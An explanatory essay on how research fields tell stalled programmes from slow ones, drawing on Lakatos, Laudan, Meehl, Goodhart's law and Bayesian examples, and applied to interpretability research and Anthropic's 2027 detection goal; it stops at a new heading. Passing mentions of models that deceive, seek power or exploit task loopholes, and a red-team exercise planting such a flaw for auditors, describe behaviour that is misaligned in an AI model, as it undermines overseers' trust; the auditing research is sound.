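# How research fields notice they are not progressing toward their stated goal

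## What does it mean for a field to stop progressing toward its goal?

A research field's *stated goal* is what its members publicly say their work is for. Cancer researchers want fewer people to die of cancer, and seismologists who work on prediction want cities to have warning before an earthquake. A field *stalls* when it keeps producing papers, winning grants and training students but gets little or no closer to its stated goal. It *drifts* when its work and measures come to serve something other than that goal, which can happen without anyone deciding on it.

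Both conditions are hard to notice from inside a field, because researchers rarely measure the goal itself. They measure something related that is quicker or cheaper to measure, and it can improve for years without progress toward the goal. A recent case comes from artificial intelligence research that tries to understand what happens inside neural networks. In Nanda (2025), *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the head of a leading team at Google DeepMind told an audience that the team had changed course in late 2025.

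### Neural networks and interpretability

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes from a large store of numbers rather than from rules a programmer wrote. It turns an input, such as a sentence, into numbers and passes them through many layers of simple arithmetic. A training procedure sets the stored numbers by adjusting them slightly, over and over, until the outputs on a mass of examples improve. The intermediate results that the network computes for a particular input are its *activations*. A researcher with access to the network can print every activation, or change one partway through the computation and see how the output changes. But there are enormous numbers of activations, and no one chose what any of them should stand for. Dario Amodei's *The Urgency of Interpretability* compares training to growing a plant, because developers set the conditions but the structure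 that emerges is hard to predict or explain.

*Interpretability* is research that tries to explain how AI models produce their outputs. Some of it stays near the surface, for instance by identifying which words of a question mattered most to the answer. *Mechanistic interpretability* is the branch that tries to explain a network by its internal computations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of the branch, says such work has to engage with the network's internals and support claims about cause and effect by intervening. For example, researchers might switch a component off to see whether a behaviour disappears. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that researchers trained to add numbers that wrap around, as hours do on a clock. A person adding hours would add and then subtract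 twelve, but the researchers understood only in retrospect that the network had learned a method built on Fourier transforms, the mathematics of waves.

### Who states the goal

No one has the authority to state a field's goal, but founders, companies and funders do it anyway. One founder is Chris Olah, whom Amodei credits with one of the first systematic attempts to open the black box and understand all its pieces. Olah worked on the problem at Google and OpenAI before he and Amodei left to start the AI company Anthropic. Writing as Anthropic's head, Amodei wants a "brain scan" that would very probably find a wide range of faults in a model, including a tendency to deceive. Sharkey and colleagues wrote their review on behalf of a funder, Schmidt Sciences, and their goals are to monitor AI systems for dangerous thinking, modify them, predict what they will do, improve them, and extract what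 they know about the world.

These statements overlap but differ. Someone could understand many pieces of a network and still have no working brain scan, which might require understanding only a few of them.

Members of a field also differ in their goals. Barez and colleagues sort current interpretability research into six orientations. "Pragmatic" researchers want safety tools soon and will accept partial understanding, while "ambitious" researchers want a complete account of the mechanism. "Developmental" researchers study how abilities form during training and mainly want a rigorous explanation, with prediction and control secondary. In *Position*, a paper on the wider area of explainable AI, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) asked 34 researchers and practitioners what their explanations had been for. Respondents could give several answers. Twenty named understanding patterns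 in data, twenty trust, eighteen debugging, and three compliance with regulations.

Whether a result counts as progress depends on the goal. The clock-arithmetic result is close to a complete success for someone who wants to know how networks compute, but at best an early step for someone who wants to catch a deceptive model. A claim that the field has stalled therefore needs to say which goal it has stalled toward. Having several goals also lets people avoid bad news by redescribing a result that fails one goal as a success at another, so it is better to judge the result against the goal they stated before it came in.

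### What researchers measure in place of the goal

A *proxy measure* is a quantity that is easier to measure than the goal and that researchers use in its place. For example, a field that wants to warn towns of floods might score its methods on an archive of old river readings. Serious floods are rare, so a forecaster who relied on new ones might wait a decade to find out whether a method works. The archive score is a proxy measure. Using one is reasonable, and the field could hardly work without one.

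Three further tools help to show whether a proxy measure still means anything.

A *downstream task* is one that can be described without the field's own concepts, and on which the field's methods can compete with methods from outside it. In flood modelling, telling the mayor by noon whether the river will flood tonight is a downstream task, but reducing the error in the soil-moisture term is not, because only a flood modeller would want that. In interpretability, a downstream task might be to identify the messages in which users ask a chatbot for help with a crime. Success on such a task is usually still a proxy for the field's stated goal, though a closer one than success on tasks that matter only to the field.

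A *baseline* is the simple or existing method that a new method has to beat. For flood forecasting, it could be the prediction that the river will be at the same level tomorrow as it is today. A method that predicts no better than this adds nothing to the town's safety, however much hydrology went into it. Barez and colleagues apply the same test to interpretability when they ask whether safety tasks can be done "just as well without interpretability methods or insights".

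A *null control* is a deliberately meaningless version of a method or object, which a sound measure should score badly. In the best-known example, described in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), researchers in 2009 put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ran an analysis that was standard at the time. The analysis found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because it tested a great many places, each with a small chance of a false alarm, and did not correct for their number. The 2025 paper repeats the exercise on the language model BERT, with random numbers in place of all its learned parameters. A simple classifier could still use this model's activations on 300 sentences from film reviews to tell praise from complaint with some accuracy, because even a random network's activations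 retain some information about the input words. Beating chance is therefore a weak test for a method that reads activations, which should also beat its own result on a randomised network.

### Four cases

Suppose someone measures the flood field's goal as the share of real floods for which towns get six hours' warning. Over five years, the archive score and that share can each rise or stay flat, which gives four cases. The numbers are invented.

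| Case | Archive score (proxy measure) | Floods with six hours' warning (goal) | What members see if they follow only the archive score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | 60 → 85 | 20% → 45% | Steady improvement |
| Drift | 60 → 85 | 20% → 21% | Steady improvement |
| Visible stall | 60 → 61 | 20% → 21% | No improvement |
| Unmeasured progress | 60 → 61 | 20% → 45% | No improvement |

Members who follow only the archive score can't distinguish progress from drift, since the score rises in both, or a visible stall from unmeasured progress, since it stays flat in both. A drifting field has stalled just as completely as one in a visible stall, but the rising score gives members no reason to ask whether it has. We call the other stall visible because members who see a flat score at least start to argue about it.

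The argument can still lead to a bad decision. Suppose half the field has spent the five years working on a new kind of river sensor. The sensor cannot raise the score because the archive holds only old readings, so a funder who trusts the score may close the only project that was saving towns.

The remedy is to measure both the proxy and the target. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how researchers evaluate language models, points out that both measures are needed to identify "proxy–target divergence", in which a proxy improves but an independently measured target does not. Its definition is broader than the drift row because it also covers a target that gets worse or remains uncertain. The uncertain case is probably the usual one in young fields, where nobody has measured the target.

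The survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that a field's members can tell whether it is progressing without a second measure. Of the 34 respondents, 26 said that explanation methods had helped them significantly or moderately. Fifteen named not knowing how to check the quality of an explanation as a difficulty, and eight had either not tested whether their explanations matched the model or had assumed that they did. The sample is small, and people who liked the tools may have been more willing to respond. The reported benefits may still be real, since someone can fix a bug with the help of an explanation whose quality she never checked. But feeling helped is weak evidence of progress when so many of the people who feel it cannot test the explanations they used.

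### Goodhart's law

The standard explanation for drift is *Goodhart's law*. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical pattern is liable to break down once officials use it to steer the economy. The familiar version, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *‘Improving ratings’*, a 1997 paper on audit in British universities. The evidence supports a weaker version, that a measure that becomes a target tends to stop tracking what its users chose it to measure.

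Part of this needs no cheating and no bad faith. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, write the measure M as the goal G plus random error:

M = G + error

Suppose there are fifteen flood-forecasting methods, three at each level of true worth from 1 to 5. At each level, the archive's score is one point too low for one method, correct for another and one point too high for the third.

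| True worth | Score, one point too low | Score, exact | Score, one point too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

Across all fifteen methods, the correlation between score and true worth is 0.87, where 0 means no linear link and 1 means a perfect one. Now the field keeps only the methods that score 4 or more. Six survive, with true worths of 3, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 5. The average score has risen from 3 to 4.67, but the average worth only from 3 to 4.33, because the cut favoured methods whose errors raised their scores. Among the survivors, the correlation is only 0.50. Three of them score exactly 4, and their true worths are 3, 4 and 5. The score separated good methods from bad ones quite well, but it is a much poorer guide to which of the good ones is best, which the field now needs to know. *Embedded Agency* (2019)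 gives an everyday example of the same effect, a basketball team that drafts its players on height alone.

Manheim and Garrabrant call this the "regressional" form and regard it as unavoidable for any inexact measure, though it is the mildest of the four they describe. In the "extremal" form, selection pushes a system into a region where the old relationship no longer holds, as when a gale exceeds what a wind gauge was built for and the gauge reads too low. The "causal" form arises when someone changes the measure without affecting the goal, such as a teacher who alters grades without teaching anyone more. The "adversarial" form requires a second party with its own aims, like the people in the (perhaps legendary) story from colonial India who bred cobras to collect the bounty on dead ones. A research field can suffer several of these together. Forecasters who tune their methods to the quirks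 of the river archive raise the score without helping any town.

A target can still be useful. In the example, selecting on the score did raise the average worth. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) mathematically distinguishes three outcomes by what happens as pressure on the proxy grows without limit. In the benign case, the proxy becomes less and less informative, but the goal still reaches its maximum. In the weak case, the proxy and the goal lose their connection, and further effort on the proxy may no longer help. In the strong case, the goal falls to its minimum. The outcome depends on the kind of error in the field's measure, and researchers cannot tell from the proxy score alone which case they are in.

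### Measure, threshold and date

Whether anyone can tell that a field has stalled also depends on how its goal is worded. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, asks eight questions written by a former director, George Heilmeier, about every programme it considers. DARPA's *Heilmeier Catechism* begins by asking for the objectives in "absolutely no jargon". It ends by asking how long the work will take and what the mid-term and final "exams" will be, which amounts to asking for a measure, a threshold and a date.

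People can check whether a field has reached its goal if the goal includes a measure, a threshold and a date. For example, anyone can look up in 2031 whether the goal "By 2030, towns will get six hours' warning of 60% of floods" was met. If the goal had no date, nobody could ever show that the field had missed it. Without the 60% threshold, a rise from 20% to 21% would count as success. A goal with no measure, such as "better protection from floods by 2030", lets both supporters and critics of the field claim the result they expected.

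Real goals often have only some of these parts. In April 2025, Amodei said Anthropic's goal was to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. This goal has a date, and "reliably" and "most" suggest a threshold, but he doesn't list the problems or name a test that would show whether the goal had been met. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve some other practical end. This definition suggests what to measure but doesn't set a threshold or a deadline.

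Individual papers tend to be even vaguer. Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model answer fixed yes-or-no questions about 617 explainability papers from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. In a hand check of 25 answers, the model's matched the researchers' 88% of the time. According to the model's answers, 77% of the papers proposed a new method and 11% formally defined any objective for explanations. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) reports that many people see interpretability as short on practical impact, and its checklist for researchers starts with "Define a clear goal".

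Some researchers think it does harm to demand that a field name a test of its progress in advance. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, an essay by the Google DeepMind team, argues that it is nearly impossible to say in advance how the most important breakthroughs will pay off, and invites readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying. This argument has some merit as advice on what to work on, but it helps less with judging progress. A researcher who cannot name a test in advance may be right to continue, but outsiders cannot tell her apart from one who is stuck.

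## Can a stalled research programme be told apart from a slow one?

Philosophers of science argued over this problem in the 1960s and 1970s, mostly with physics and chemistry in mind. They knew that good scientists often keep a theory after it has failed a test, and they wanted to say when this is reasonable and when it is stubborn. The best-known answer comes from a 1970 essay by the philosopher Imre Lakatos, reprinted in *The methodology of scientific research programmes* (1978).

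### Progressive and degenerating programmes

Lakatos judged series of theories rather than single ones. The theories in a *research programme* share a *hard core*, a few central claims that supporters have decided not to give up. A *protective belt* of further assumptions surrounds the core, and supporters may change these when a prediction fails. The hard core of Newton's programme was his three laws of motion and his law of gravitation. To predict where a planet will appear tonight, an astronomer needs more than those laws and also has to assume, for example, how heavy the planets are and how the atmosphere bends light. When a planet strayed from its predicted path, Newtonians changed one of these assumptions and kept the laws.

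Lakatos defended this practice on two conditions. Each change must predict some *novel* fact, which neither rival theories nor common knowledge gave any reason to expect, and now and then one of these predictions must come true. He called a programme that meets both conditions *progressive*. A programme is *degenerating* if its supporters only explain facts after they are discovered, or if their new predictions keep failing.

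It can take a long time to find out whether a programme is stalled or slow. In the 1840s Uranus was off its predicted course, so Urbain Le Verrier and others proposed an unseen planet and calculated its position. Astronomers found Neptune close to that spot in 1846. Mercury was off course too, and Le Verrier proposed another unseen planet, which nobody ever found. Both proposals explained the problem in the same way, and only the later searches distinguished the successful one from the failed one. Even then, as Lakatos points out, astronomers tolerated the Mercury problem for decades. They came to see it as a refutation of Newton only after Einstein's theory explained it better.

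A programme can also drift, solving problem after problem while moving away from its goal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Imre Lakatos* describes a 1968 paper in which Lakatos criticised the philosopher Rudolf Carnap for this. Carnap had set out to show how observations can partly confirm a scientific theory. This raised smaller problems, which raised smaller ones still, and he ended up writing technical papers about drawing coloured balls from an urn. Because he solved many of these small problems, his supporters saw a busy and successful programme. Lakatos didn't object to a change of problem if the new one was more interesting, but in the extreme case researchers solve "no other problems but those which one has oneself created".

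### How long to wait

Lakatos's favourite example of patience comes from chemistry. In 1815 William Prout proposed that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole numbers. Many measured weights were not, and chlorine's came out at about 35.5. Prout's supporters blamed impure samples and spent decades improving purification methods. Jean Stas gave up in 1860 and declared the idea baseless, but others carried on. After 1910, Ernest Rutherford's school worked out that an element can be a mixture of atoms that differ in weight but behave identically in chemical reactions. Chlorine is such a mixture, so no chemical purification could have helped.

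Lakatos concluded that nobody had ever had a rational reason to drop Prout's programme, but he also said that the solution was a side-result of work in a distant programme. Prout's followers preserved a good idea, but they could have purified chlorine for another century without getting any closer to the solution. Anyone judging the programme as a whole would have missed either that its idea was sound or that its method had stalled.

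Lakatos's friend and critic Paul Feyerabend objected in *Consolations for the Specialist* that such a standard has no practical force without a time limit, because what looks like degeneration may be the start of a long advance. But any time limit would be open to the objection Lakatos had made to rejecting a theory at its first failure. If scientists may wait, Feyerabend asked, "why not wait a little longer?" He thought Lakatos had kept his standards only as a "verbal ornament".

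Lakatos replied that Feyerabend had confused judging a programme with telling people what to do about it. He thought someone could rationally stay with a degenerating programme even after a rival had overtaken it, provided she didn't deny its poor record or deceive herself about the size of the risk. He also insisted that the scores of both sides be "recorded and publicly displayed at all times".

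This works fairly well for an individual scientist. She and her critics can agree on the programme's record and still disagree about whether she should continue with it, because she may have more patience than they do, or fewer other ideas. It works much less well for her funders. In his printed reply, Lakatos says that journals should refuse most papers from a degenerating programme and that research foundations should refuse it money, although the encyclopedia entry presents him as declining to advise grant-giving agencies. A foundation that follows this advice has to choose a date to stop funding, which raises Feyerabend's question again. In a field that needs salaries and expensive equipment, a programme usually ends when its funding does.

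In 1974 Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's active help, argued that research explaining group differences in IQ scores by environment was degenerating compared with research explaining them by heredity. In 1987 James Flynn reported score gains between generations that were far too large for heredity to explain. A foundation that had acted on Urbach's verdict would have stopped funding the environmental research before it moved ahead.

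The score itself is also open to dispute, because people can disagree about which facts count as novel. Johann Balmer had published a formula for the lines in hydrogen's spectrum long before Niels Bohr derived it from his model of the atom. Lakatos argued that it could count as a novel fact in hindsight, once Bohr's programme had proved itself. Later he accepted a proposal from his colleague Elie Zahar to count a known fact as novel if nobody had designed the programme to explain it. Zahar's rule is reasonable, but a public score doesn't protect supporters from self-deception if they can choose the scoring rule after seeing the results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Feyerabend's dilemma "still, very much, an open problem".

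### Accepting a theory and pursuing it

In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), the American philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished accepting a theory from pursuing it, two decisions that Lakatos's critics had tended to treat as one. To *accept* a theory is to treat it as if it were true, for instance by building a bridge that relies on it. To *pursue* it is to spend time developing it. Laudan argued that scientists should accept the theories that have solved the most, and the most important, problems so far. Von Eckardt (1990) reports, and goes on to criticise, his rule for pursuit, which is that it is rational to pursue a research tradition if it has a higher rate of progress than any of its rivals (*Some Remarks on Laudan’s Theory of Scientific Rationality*). A research tradition is roughly what Lakatos meant by a programme, and its rate of progress is how well its theories solve problems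 over time.

Suppose one tradition in flood forecasting has solved forty problems in thirty years, but only one of them in the last five. A newer tradition has solved six, all in the last three years. A mayor deciding tonight whether to evacuate should rely on the old tradition, but a graduate student can reasonably join the new one. This removes much of the apparent conflict between patience and good judgement, because the student doesn't have to believe that the new methods are already better.

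But the rate is easy to inflate. *In Praise of Truth and Substantive Rationality* (1978), summarizing Laudan's theory, notes that he has to count and weigh solved problems, and that the research tradition sets the problems and ranks them by importance. A field drifting from its goal could therefore have an excellent rate. Carnap's urn problems, for example, would count because his tradition thought them important. To detect a stall, one would have to count only the problems that people outside the tradition also want solved.

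The rule also only compares traditions with one another. It favours the fastest, which may still be making no progress toward its goal. Laudan replied to critics in *Philosophy of Progress* that his work was meant as a "reasonably faithful account of the factors that go into scientific decision-making". If he is right, his account helps explain why researchers flock to a field whose scores are rising fast, but it doesn't show that they should.

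### Theories that fade away

Lakatos and Laudan both assume that someone keeps track of a programme's results, but the psychologist Paul Meehl thought that nobody did so in large parts of his own discipline. In *Theoretical Risks and Tabular Asterisks*, Meehl (1978) contrasted the developed sciences with the "soft" areas of psychology, such as clinical, social and personality psychology. In the developed sciences, he said, a theory either becomes part of established knowledge or is abandoned when facts contradict it. In soft psychology, he said, researchers greet a new theory with enthusiasm and apply it widely, make excuses for the negative and inconsistent results that follow, and finally lose interest and move on, so that theories come and go "more as a function of baffled boredom than anything else".

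Meehl's example from his student days was "level of aspiration", the standard people set for their own performance. Around 1940 the journals were full of it, and researchers measured it in people with schizophrenia, young offenders and honours students. When he looked in textbooks some thirty-five years later, he found a couple of sentences on it or nothing, though no one had refuted it. A newer example was the "risky shift", the idea that groups take greater risks than individuals. Dorwin Cartwright reviewed 196 papers on it from the 1960s and concluded that they had left unanswered the original question of how the risk-taking of real groups compares with that of individuals. Meehl (1990) described the same cycle again twelve years later.

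Meehl listed twenty reasons why the human mind is hard to study, but he put part of the blame on weak tests. Psychologists relied heavily on *significance tests*. In such a test, the researcher assumes a *null hypothesis*, usually that two groups do not differ at all, and calculates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one in the data. If chance would rarely do so, she rejects the null hypothesis and counts this in favour of her theory. Meehl objected that the null hypothesis is almost always false, because nearly any two groups of people differ at least slightly in nearly anything.

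The outcome then depends mostly on the size of the study. If the true difference is a tenth of a standard deviation, which for men's height would be about 7 millimetres, the usual test detects it about 11% of the time with 100 people in each group and more than 99% of the time with 5,000. A psychological theory that predicts only "some difference" will therefore tend to fail in small studies and succeed in large ones, whether or not it is any good. Together, such results look like mixed evidence and give nobody a reason to accept or drop the theory.

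Meehl recommended predictions that could easily turn out wrong, ideally of a specific number that researchers can estimate in several independent ways. If a theory is too rough for that, he suggested predicting a range, an ordering or the shape of a curve. This is close to Lakatos's demand that a programme predict novel facts. Someone with a wrong theory could easily be right that two groups will differ, but would need great luck to be right about where to find Neptune.

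### How much a failed test should count

Probability theory makes these ideas more exact. Suppose a field has a new method and its members put the probability that it is useful at 0.60. They test it against a baseline on a series of downstream tasks. A useful method, they think, beats the baseline on half of such tasks. A useless one still wins a tenth of the time, through luck or some quirk of the data. (All of these numbers are invented.)

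Bayes' rule gives the new probability after the method fails on one task. A useful method fails with probability 0.5 and a useless one with probability 0.9, so

P(useful | failure) = (0.60 × 0.5) / (0.60 × 0.5 + 0.40 × 0.9) = 0.30 / 0.66 ≈ 0.45

One failure should lower the members' confidence but not eliminate it. After five independent failures, the 0.5 becomes 0.5⁵, the 0.9 becomes 0.9⁵, and the probability falls to about 0.07.

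The calculation is often easier with odds, the probability that the method is useful divided by the probability that it is not. The odds start at 0.60 / 0.40 = 1.5. Each failure multiplies them by 0.5 / 0.9, or about 0.56, and each success multiplies them by 0.5 / 0.1 = 5. One success therefore makes up for nearly three failures. A method that succeeds on more than about 27% of its tasks will tend to gain credibility even if it fails on most of them, which puts a number on Lakatos's "every now and then".

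Now suppose the method is useful but its benefits appear slowly, so it would beat the baseline on only a fifth of the tasks. A failure is then much weaker evidence that the method is not useful, because even a useful method of this kind would fail on most tasks.

| Failures in a row | Probability of "useful", if a useful method wins half the time | Probability of "useful", if a useful method wins a fifth of the time |
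|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 0.07 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.004 | 0.32 |
| 25 | below 0.001 | 0.07 |

Five failures count against the slow method about as much as one does against the fast method, and twenty-five failures bring the slow method down to 0.07. So a funder can in principle tell a slow programme from a stalled one, but slower programmes need more tests. A funder who stopped after five straight failures would wrongly drop about a third of the slow but useful methods.

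This partly answers Feyerabend. No single time limit suits every programme, but if supporters say in advance how often they expect to succeed, a limit follows from their estimate. If they claim a success rate of one in two, five failures should worry them a great deal. If they then retreat to one in five, they have made the kind of after-the-fact repair that Lakatos warned about, and they have also made the programme less attractive to fund. Even a 0.07 chance of success can justify another year of work if success would be worth more than about fourteen times what the year costs. Lakatos was right that appraising a programme is separate from deciding whether to continue it, but a funder has to do both.

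### Scores that cannot fail

Suppose the field also has its own score, which improves in eight papers out of ten whether the method is useful or useless. Each improvement multiplies the odds that the method is useful by 0.8 / 0.8 = 1, so the probability is still 0.60 after twenty improvements, or after two hundred. A measure gives information about progress only if failure would change its result. Meehl's large studies had nearly this defect, since they would find "some difference" in either case.

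Members of a field rarely know these probabilities, but they can use a null control, such as a randomised network, to check whether a useless method would score badly instead of assuming that it would. Researchers have since used such a control to test the scores of sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that break a model's activations into simpler parts.

### Tests that share a fault

The fall from 0.60 to 0.07 also assumed that the five failures were independent, meaning that once we know whether the method is useful, the result of one test doesn't help us predict the next. Real tests often share a dataset, code or a research team. In the extreme case, the five tests are really one test run five times, and the probability should fall only to 0.45. For an intermediate case, suppose there is an even chance that a shared factor forces all five tests to have the same result, and that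 otherwise they are independent. Five failures then lower the probability to about 0.35.

If the failures share a bug that would have made any method fail, they are no evidence against this one. Successes that are not independent can be overcounted in the same way. One success raises the estimated probability that the method is useful from 0.60 to 0.88. Five independent successes would make its usefulness practically certain, but five successes on near-copies of one task should leave the estimate close to 0.88. Three failures found by separate teams on different models and data can therefore be stronger evidence about a method than ten from a single laboratory.

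## What goal did interpretability set itself, and could it be measured?

To tell a slow field from a stalled one, outsiders need to know what its members would count as success. Interpretability researchers have defined success differently over the years, and Sharkey and colleagues describe three threads of work that roughly follow these changes. Much early research aimed to build models simple enough for people to read. As neural networks grew, researchers tried to explain why a model had made a particular decision. Later, mechanistic interpretability researchers began studying how a model solves a whole class of problems.

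### A word with several meanings

Zachary Lipton noticed early on that researchers often called a model interpretable without explaining what they meant. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), he pointed out that some wanted a model that users could trust, while others wanted clues about cause and effect or a way to check that decisions were fair. They also disagreed about what makes a model interpretable. Some meant *transparency*, meaning roughly that a person can follow how the model works. Others meant *post-hoc* explanation, such as a caption or highlighted image that accompanies a decision but may not describe how the model reached it.

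A model can be interpretable in one of these senses and opaque in another. Linear models, which multiply each input by a fixed weight and add up the results, are reputed to be easier to interpret than neural networks. But a person could work through a linear model by hand only if it had few inputs, say ten rather than a hundred thousand, and might find a small neural network easier to follow than the larger linear model. Experiments can't settle which model is more interpretable until researchers choose which meaning of "interpretable" to use.

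Lipton did find that the different motives had something in common, which was that people ask for an interpretation when a model's score on test data leaves out something they care about. In one of his examples, a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as lower risk. This was accurate because those patients had received more aggressive treatment. But if a hospital had used the model to decide whom to treat first, patients with asthma would have received less care, and nobody could have foreseen this from the model's high score on old records alone.

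This makes interpretability hard to measure almost by definition, since people want it to find faults their existing measures miss. Researchers can still test it on known faults. For example, they could show the pneumonia model to two groups of doctors, give only one group explanations, and count how many in each group notice the asthma problem.

### Tests with and without people

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) proposed the most influential plan for such tests in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. They counted a system as interpretable if it can be explained in terms a person understands, and sorted evaluations into three levels.

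At the most demanding level, real users do the real task. For example, doctors might diagnose patients with the system's help while researchers check whether its explanations lead the doctors to catch more errors. An important baseline is how much human-written explanations help with the same task. At the middle level, ordinary people do a simplified task, such as reading an explanation and predicting the model's output. At the least demanding level, researchers score a formal property of the model, such as how few inputs it uses, without human participants.

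Doshi-Velez and Kim thought the cheapest level, a proxy measure, was acceptable for a kind of model already validated in experiments with people, and possibly for a method that is still immature or a case where human experiments would be unethical. They asked researchers to match the test to the claim, so anyone who says a method helps doctors has to test it on doctors or on a closely related task. They also proposed a large grid, with a row for each real task and a column for each method, to record how well people did with each combination. A completed grid would help researchers find which cheap measures predict real benefits, but each cell would need an expensive experiment.

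### DARPA's four-year programme

By then DARPA, the US defence research agency whose Heilmeier questions ask for mid-term and final exams, had designed a programme that included such exams. The programme's call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), set the goal of helping users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. A typical user would be an intelligence analyst deciding which of an algorithm's recommendations to pursue.

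The plan for measuring this was unusually concrete. Users would do tasks with the help of a system and its explanations, and a government evaluator would measure the system's accuracy and how much the explanations helped. The evaluator would also test existing techniques with a basic interface, as a baseline. Research teams would work on test problems they chose for 18 months and then on common problems for 30 months, with final results due in 2021. But the call did not specify how much improvement would count as success, and it described measuring the effect of an explanation as "a research challenge in its own right".

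After the programme ended, its managers and its evaluator wrote *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021), which reviews what succeeded and failed. They had dropped the common problems because it seemed more valuable to try many approaches in many areas. The evaluation team developed a system for scoring how well each team had designed its user studies. This probably led to better studies, but it also removed the direct comparison between methods that DARPA had promised in its call. One failure was easy to identify because DARPA had asked for a computational model, by a set date, that could predict how well an explanation would work, and the team responsible produced only descriptive models.

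*Explainable AI (XAI)*, a set of slides by Turek, the programme's later manager, reports that about 12,700 people took part in the user studies. Participants preferred systems that explained their decisions, but explanations improved participants' performance only when the task was hard enough for help to matter. Explanations were more useful when the AI was wrong, and the effort of reading them could make users perform worse. Measuring only what users liked would have missed these limits. Measuring how much users trust a system has the same weakness, because appropriate trust should fall when the system is wrong.

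Others had less success with real applications. Chen and Talwalkar (2023), in *Are model explanations useful in practice?*, reported that explanations did not help with fraud detection or with matching papers to peer reviewers.

### Taking the network apart

Mechanistic researchers started from the network instead of its users. In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues set out a research programme called "Circuits". According to Barez and colleagues, it treated neural networks as interpretable features connected by understandable algorithms. A *feature* is something in the input that the network represents, such as a wheel, and a *circuit* is a group of connected features that carries out part of the computation. In Amodei's example from an image-recognition network, a car detector responds to wheel detectors that are active below the car.

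Interpretability aimed to reverse-engineer neural networks. Sharkey and colleagues divide this into three steps: breaking the network into parts, forming a hypothesis about what each part does, and testing that hypothesis.

An obvious measure for this goal is the share of the network that researchers have explained. Amodei reports that Anthropic used sparse autoencoders to find over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized commercial model. He thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, so the features found would be at most about 3% of the total. But the billion is a guess, and the number found depends partly on how many features the researchers set the autoencoder to look for.

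Amodei also doubts that a complete list of a model's concepts and circuits would be enough. He thinks there would still be a gap between theory and practical value. For someone whose goal is safety, the share of a model that has been explained is therefore another proxy measure, and nobody has shown how closely it tracks safety.

Sharkey and colleagues try to close this gap by defining understanding in terms of successful predictions or some other practical result. The predictions should hold "even on arbitrary inputs", which is easy to turn into a test. Researchers could write down what they expect a network to do with a thousand unusual inputs and then run it. The baseline would be the predictions of people who had seen only the network's past outputs.

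The "or" makes the definition much easier to satisfy. A team that fails to predict a network's behaviour can still claim understanding if its work leads to a slightly better way of controlling the network. That may be a real achievement, but it isn't what most people would expect "understanding" to mean. Researchers have also argued about whether practical usefulness is the right test. The review says the field has "considerable distance to cover" before it makes satisfactory progress toward most of its goals.

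### "Most model problems" by 2027

Amodei's essay of April 2025 states Anthropic's goal to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. It also gives a separate, personal forecast. If the field continues on its current path, Amodei would "bet strongly" on a true "MRI for AI" within 5 to 10 years, or between 2030 and 2035. He describes this MRI as a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI.

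The two goals seem much the same, and the dates probably differ because they answer different questions. Amodei thinks AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as early as 2026 or 2027, and he considers it basically unacceptable to be ignorant of how they work. So 2027 seems to be when he thinks people will need the tool, and 2030 to 2035 when he thinks researchers will have it. The 2027 version might instead only have to work on less advanced models, but he doesn't say so. If the dates do answer different questions, missing the 2027 goal would be weak evidence of a stall, because the company's head already thought the work would probably take longer.

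The wording makes the goal hard to check. Amodei doesn't define "problems" beyond listing what the "brain scan" he hopes for should find: deception, power-seeking, weaknesses to jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions), the model's general cognitive strengths and weaknesses, "and much more". Nobody knows how many such problems a real model has, so nobody can work out whether a tool has found most of them.

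One way around this is for researchers to plant the flaws themselves, so that they know the total and can count the misses. Amodei describes an experiment in which a "red team" deliberately gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task, and several "blue teams" tried to find it. Multiple blue teams succeeded, and some of them used interpretability tools productively. However, planted flaws may be easier to find than those that arise in ordinary training. The test would also need blue teams without interpretability tools to measure how much the tools contributed.

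"Reliably" and "most" can also conflict. In an invented example, researchers plant each of 20 kinds of flaw in ten different models, which gives 200 flawed models. Tool A finds 11 of the kinds in nine of the ten models and never finds the other nine kinds. Tool B finds every kind in six of the ten models.

| | Kinds of flaw found at least 90% of the time | Flawed models found |
|---|---|---|
| Tool A | 11 of 20 | 99 of 200 |
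| Tool B | 0 of 20 | 120 of 200 |

Tool A reliably detects most kinds of problem but misses just over half of the flawed models. Tool B finds most of the flawed models but doesn't reliably detect any kind of problem. Anthropic could declare success with either, depending on how it interpreted the wording of its goal. A third tool that flagged every model would find all 200 flawed ones, so the goal also needs a limit on false alarms. The deadline is also unclear, because "by 2027" could mean the start or the end of the year.

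Anthropic has since published a dated safety roadmap. It could settle most of this by publishing a list of problems, a target detection rate and a limit on false alarms before it runs the test.

### Warnings and what researchers did about them

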